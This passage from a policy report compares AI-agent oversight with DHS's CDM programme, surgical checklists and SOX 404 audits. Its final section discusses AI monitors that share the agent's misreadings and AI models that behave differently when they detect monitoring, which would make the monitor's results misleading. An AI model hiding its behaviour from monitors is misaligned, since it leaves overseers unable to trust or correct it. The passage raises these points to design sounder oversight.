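| 3. What is happening on the network | 97% of agencies served in fiscal year 2017 | No agency had finished |
| Full operation | June 2018 | Postponed to December 2018, and later to September 2022 |

Phase 3 was still incomplete years later. GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) found that 21 of the 23 agencies had not fully implemented the tools for network security and data protection. Several said they were waiting for guidance. In 2018, 22 of the 23 had already told GAO that they wanted more guidance on the programme. DHS has now promised a roadmap for the network security and data protection tools by the end of 2026.

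**Local resistance.** DHS had trouble introducing CDM even in its own offices, where it spent $180 million between 2013 and 2020. It first told all its units to use the same tools, but many wanted to keep their own, and the department either could not or did not make them comply. The first dashboard crashed soon after launch, and DHS never recovered it.

In May 2019, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) let its units use their existing tools. Officials told the inspector general that this increased participation but made the data harder to combine. DHS also set no deadline for replacing the old tools, so some units removed them and still had no substitute in August 2020. In March 2020, the dashboard held only 40% of the required data on hardware and 16% of that on known security weaknesses.

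The benefits agency could avoid much of this by letting departments choose their own monitoring software but requiring a common record format. Every tool would have to send the same fields with the same reference numbers. A department could switch off its old monitor only after the new one had sent complete data for a month.

GAO's *DHS and Selected Agencies Need to Address Shortcomings in Implementation* (2020) examined three agencies in detail and found that all three had working dashboards, but none used them to make security decisions, mainly because the data were poor. In one part of one agency's network, about 40% of devices had at least two identifiers, so 1,000 devices would have appeared as at least 1,400.

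DHS wrote a plan for improving the data, but in 2025, 20 of 23 agencies still reported problems with data quality or with combining data from different sources. Seven had to correct data by hand for their annual security reports, three of them for every report. GAO recommended that DHS add milestones to the plan. DHS accepted the recommendation, but replied that improving data was a continuing duty rather than one driven by milestones. GAO's approach is more sensible given the results so far, because work without deadlines is easy to put off.

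Officials at all eight agencies that GAO interviewed for the 2020 report had underestimated or not fully planned for the staff time CDM would take. Officials at one agency did not know beforehand that their own staff would have to install the hardware. Five agencies said the contractors' first staff were highly skilled but their replacements were not always as good.

DHS began to collect monthly ratings of contractors and link their fees to performance, including whether they kept key staff. It also gave each agency a named manager to contact. In 2025, 12 of 23 agencies still reported turnover at the contractors or at the cybersecurity agency that runs the programme, so the fees had at best a limited effect. The named contacts may have worked better, since 17 of the 21 agencies that had raised problems were at least somewhat satisfied with how the programme office resolved them. Fifteen agencies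 had trouble with running costs, partly because DHS paid only at the start and the agencies then had to take over the funding.

CDM was late but had some value. By 2025, 22 of 23 agencies said it had helped reduce their exposure to attack, and 14 said it had improved their response to incidents. These figures reflect the agencies' opinions and don't measure how many attacks were prevented.

The inspector general also found 11 serious weaknesses in CDM's own servers and databases at DHS. Staff did not know whether a contractor or the data centre was responsible for fixing the databases. It can also be unclear who should fix weaknesses in an AI monitor, so the benefits agency should list the monitor in its inventory with a named owner, like any other system.

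### The surgical safety checklist

The CDM programme struggled to install its tools. Hospitals adopted the surgical checklist quickly, but it did not always save lives.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, and reads out questions such as whether this is the right patient and whether the sponges have been counted. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists* quotes these as relative falls of 47% and 36%. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the fall.

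The UK and Canada then made such checklists compulsory, according to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*. The province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced its checklist. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a relative fall of 8.5% that was not statistically significant. The results were consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they rule out a benefit as large as 47% but not one of 20% or less.

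The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that Ontario's surgical teams had probably not really used the checklist, although hospitals reported using it in almost every operation. Such reports can be wrong. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a US children's hospital whose records showed that teams always completed the checks required before the first cut. On average, the teams carried out 4 of the 13 checks, and no team did them all. If proper use cuts deaths by 47% and improper use has no effect, Ontario's 8.5% reduction would mean that teams used the checklist properly in about 18% of operations.

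Another explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact* found that patients' odds of dying fell by almost 30% at a Chilean hospital, and suggests that checklists help most where care is not yet of a high standard. The 2009 results give this some support. In the four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance, while in the other four they fell from 2.1% to 1.0%.

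Results from later studies also vary. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* cites an Australian study in which deaths fell by 23.3%, and an Italian one in which deaths within 90 days of surgery fell by 27% but deaths within 30 days did not fall. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that deaths among surgical patients in Scotland fell by 36.6% after hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. The rest of the safety programme may explain some of the difference.

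The best test of Leape's argument would be to help hospitals use the checklist properly and see whether fewer patients die, and South Carolina came close to doing this. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues describe a voluntary 12-part programme there that treated the checklist as a change in how teams behave (*Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*). Each hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives. In the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. In the state's other hospitals, it rose from 3.50% to 3.71%.

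Hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it may be better run than others, so the programme may not be the only cause of their better results. Still, Leape's explanation probably accounts for part of Ontario's result. Ontario counted completed checklists, and nobody measured across the province whether the teams had carried out the checks.

The benefits agency would repeat that mistake if it counted approved alerts. It should instead compare what officers record with what they do. If officers mark "file checked" on every alert but the log shows that they opened only 60% of the files, the form is not working, and the agency should ask officers why. Perhaps the file takes two minutes to load, which training would not fix.

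### Reports on financial controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of companies listed on US stock markets to report every year on whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. An outside auditor must then give an opinion on those controls.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated in 2003 that the managers' part would cost an average of $91,000 a company each year. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, 217 companies reported an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The figures are not directly comparable, because the SEC left out the auditor's fee and the surveyed companies were large, with average revenue of $5 billion. But those differences do not easily explain such a wide gap.

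Large companies had to comply from November 2004. Companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors were due to follow in April 2005, but the SEC repeatedly postponed their deadline. Their managers began reporting in December 2007. The requirement for an auditor's opinion had still not taken effect for these companies in 2010, when Congress permanently exempted them from it.

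The small companies' complaint was reasonable, because much of the cost of an audit is fixed. If an audit of AI oversight cost $100,000 a year, the benefits agency would pay about 1.4 cents per agent action, while a local office whose agent takes 200 actions a day would pay $1.37.

In 2007, regulators replaced the original audit standard with one that required auditors to focus on the controls most likely to let a serious error through. The SEC's staff then surveyed companies and found that the average cost of compliance had fallen 19%, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Companies were also getting better at complying, so the new standard probably doesn't account for the whole fall.

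The benefits are harder to measure. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared similar companies on either side of the $75 million limit. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended, but compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall. GAO found in 2013 that exempt companies had generally been more likely than others to correct their published accounts, though this may be partly because exempt companies are smaller.

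Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that small companies exempt from the outside check of their controls saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in earnings because they left weak controls unrepaired. Iliev's study does not necessarily conflict with this one, since it covered the early years, when the check was expensive. Together they suggest that Congress should have made the check cheaper for small companies instead of removing it. A government that regulates AI could make outside checks cheaper by paying for shared auditors and test cases.

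A fixed limit also gives organisations a way to avoid the rules. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found signs that some companies kept themselves below the $75 million limit, for example by investing less. Federal agencies can avoid the rules for high-impact AI far more easily, by relabelling a system as not high-impact.

### Recognising a stalled rollout

The table lists signs that a manager can check without waiting for an audit.

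| Barrier | Sign | Remedy tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Launch dates hold while monitoring dates slip | Section 404 bound all large listed companies at once | They complied; small companies won delays and an exemption |
| Administrative burden | Staff spend longer documenting reviews than doing them | Auditors focused on the most serious risks | Section 404 costs fell by 19%, partly through practice |
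| Running costs | The budget pays for installation but not the following years | CDM's managers are merging licences and helping agencies with budgets | 15 of 23 agencies still had trouble in 2025 |
| Scarce expertise | Only the contractor can explain an alert | CDM linked contractors' fees to keeping skilled staff | 12 of 23 agencies still reported outside turnover |
| Too much to review | The queue grows, or officers clear it faster without more staff | Companies limited agents to tasks whose results people can check | Agents stayed in use, but checking remained a bottleneck |
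| Bad data | Nobody uses the dashboard to make a decision | DHS wrote a data plan without milestones | 20 of 23 agencies still had problems |
| Box-ticking | Records show nearly 100% completion but observers see much less | South Carolina's hospitals trained whole teams, with executives involved | Deaths fell while they rose at other hospitals |
| Local resistance | Departments keep their old tools and send little data | DHS let its units choose their tools | Participation rose, but the data became harder to combine |
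| Fear of liability | Staff phone in problems, and risk reports stay in draft | US aviation protects people who report their own mistakes | About 100,000 reports a year |
| Dislike of being watched | Use of approved tools falls but the amount of work does not | Employers explained the monitoring and made it less intrusive | Workers' attitudes were better; performance did not improve |

Setting a deadline is seldom enough to fix slow adoption. It can work for a narrow technical task, such as complying with the federal order on forged email, though only 2 of the 23 agencies had met every requirement of that order a month before the final date. CDM's deadlines passed while agencies still lacked the guidance, staff or data they needed. If the benefits agency's monitoring dates slip, the executive owner should first find out which of these is missing, and should delay the launch by as long as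 the monitoring is delayed.

### The fear that records create liability

Logs of an AI system's mistakes could be used as evidence in court. Rao and colleagues report that organisations have little incentive to share incidents, and that some people prefer to withhold unfavourable information even when it would help others. They also cite legal exposure as a reason developers disclose little about their data.

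Companies have some reason to fear disclosing weak controls. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, studied companies that had to correct their published accounts. Those that had already disclosed weak controls were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits and to change managers and auditors. The law was meant to encourage candour, but these companies seem to have suffered for it, perhaps because a disclosed weakness shows that managers knew about the problem.

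US aviation has tried to remove the penalty for reporting. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year, so people will report their mistakes under these terms, but that figure doesn't measure how many accidents the reports have prevented.

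The benefits agency's promise not to punish staff who report honest mistakes works in a similar way, but the agency can't protect itself from claimants' lawsuits. It shouldn't try to, because a claimant who loses her home over a wrongful suspension may need the log as evidence. The agency should make it riskier for managers to stay silent about a problem than to report it. It could treat a late or missing incident report as a more serious failing than the incident, and forbid anyone to leave a risk report in draft for more than a month. Officials left legal advice on Robodebt in draft in 2018, and the scheme continued for another year.

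### Staff who resist monitoring

An AI oversight layer also monitors the people who work with the system, and some of them will avoid it. A participant at the NIST workshops pointed out that organisations don't know who is using which AI systems, including on personal devices. Rao and colleagues note that staff may use personal accounts even when their employer provides an approved tool.

Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples covering about 23,000 workers and found that electronic monitoring did not improve performance and slightly increased stress. Workers had better attitudes where employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive. Most of this research concerns monitoring of the workers themselves, so staff may mind less when the main target is an AI agent.

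Suppose officers' use of the approved drafting tool at the benefits agency falls by half in a month, but they send as many letters as before. They may be writing letters themselves or pasting claimants' details into a public chatbot. The agency should ask them why before it blocks anything, because they may find the tool slow or fear that the log feeds into performance reviews.

The surgical checklist is a somewhat encouraging example, even though some senior surgeons disliked having to answer questions aloud in front of junior staff. South Carolina's programme involved clinicians in leading the change instead of imposing a form on them. Case officers could similarly help decide what the review screen shows and which alerts waste time.

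### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI systems change much faster than operating theatres or accounting departments. DHS took seven years to collect less than half of the data it needed about its own computers. If the benefits agency took 18 months to install its monitor and the contractor replaced the model every four months, the model would change four times before the monitor was ready. Participants in the NIST workshop complained that vendors added features faster than organisations could work out how to monitor them. The agency should therefore start with the parts that will still work when the model changes, such as the gateway, the log and the inserted test cases.

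The volume of work is also far greater. A surgical team may use its checklist a few times a day, and a company reports on its financial controls once a year. The agency's agent acts 20,000 times a day, so a remedy that depends on people pausing before each action will not work for it. South Carolina's methods could help the officers who review the 63 daily alerts, but they cannot address harmful actions that raise no alert.

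The most important difference is that the monitor may be an AI model. A surgeon's misconceptions don't affect a paper checklist, but a monitor built on the same model as the agent may misread a document in the same way. Suppose the monitor normally catches 90% of harmful actions, but 6 of the 20 that occur at the agency each day come from a misreading that both models share. The monitor misses those 6 and catches 90% of the other 14, so it catches only about 63% overall. Test cases will reveal this only if they include that kind of document. The agency can reduce the risk by using a model from another company and by keeping fixed rules for the most harmful actions.

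Some AI models also behave differently when they can tell that someone is monitoring them. People do this too, which is one reason an observer in an operating theatre may see more careful work than usual. But a surgical team that behaves well for an observer is actually doing the checks, whereas a model that hides its behaviour could make the monitor's results misleading.

In other respects, AI is easier to oversee than the earlier systems. The benefits agency can insert a wrongful suspension every day, with little effort, to test whether its officers catch it, whereas nobody can insert a fake patient into an operating theatre to see whether the team notices that it is about to operate on the wrong knee. Ontario would have needed observers in 101 hospitals to learn whether teams used the checklist. The agency's managers would have less excuse for not knowing whether officers check cases,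 because its log already records whether an officer opened the file before approving a suspension.
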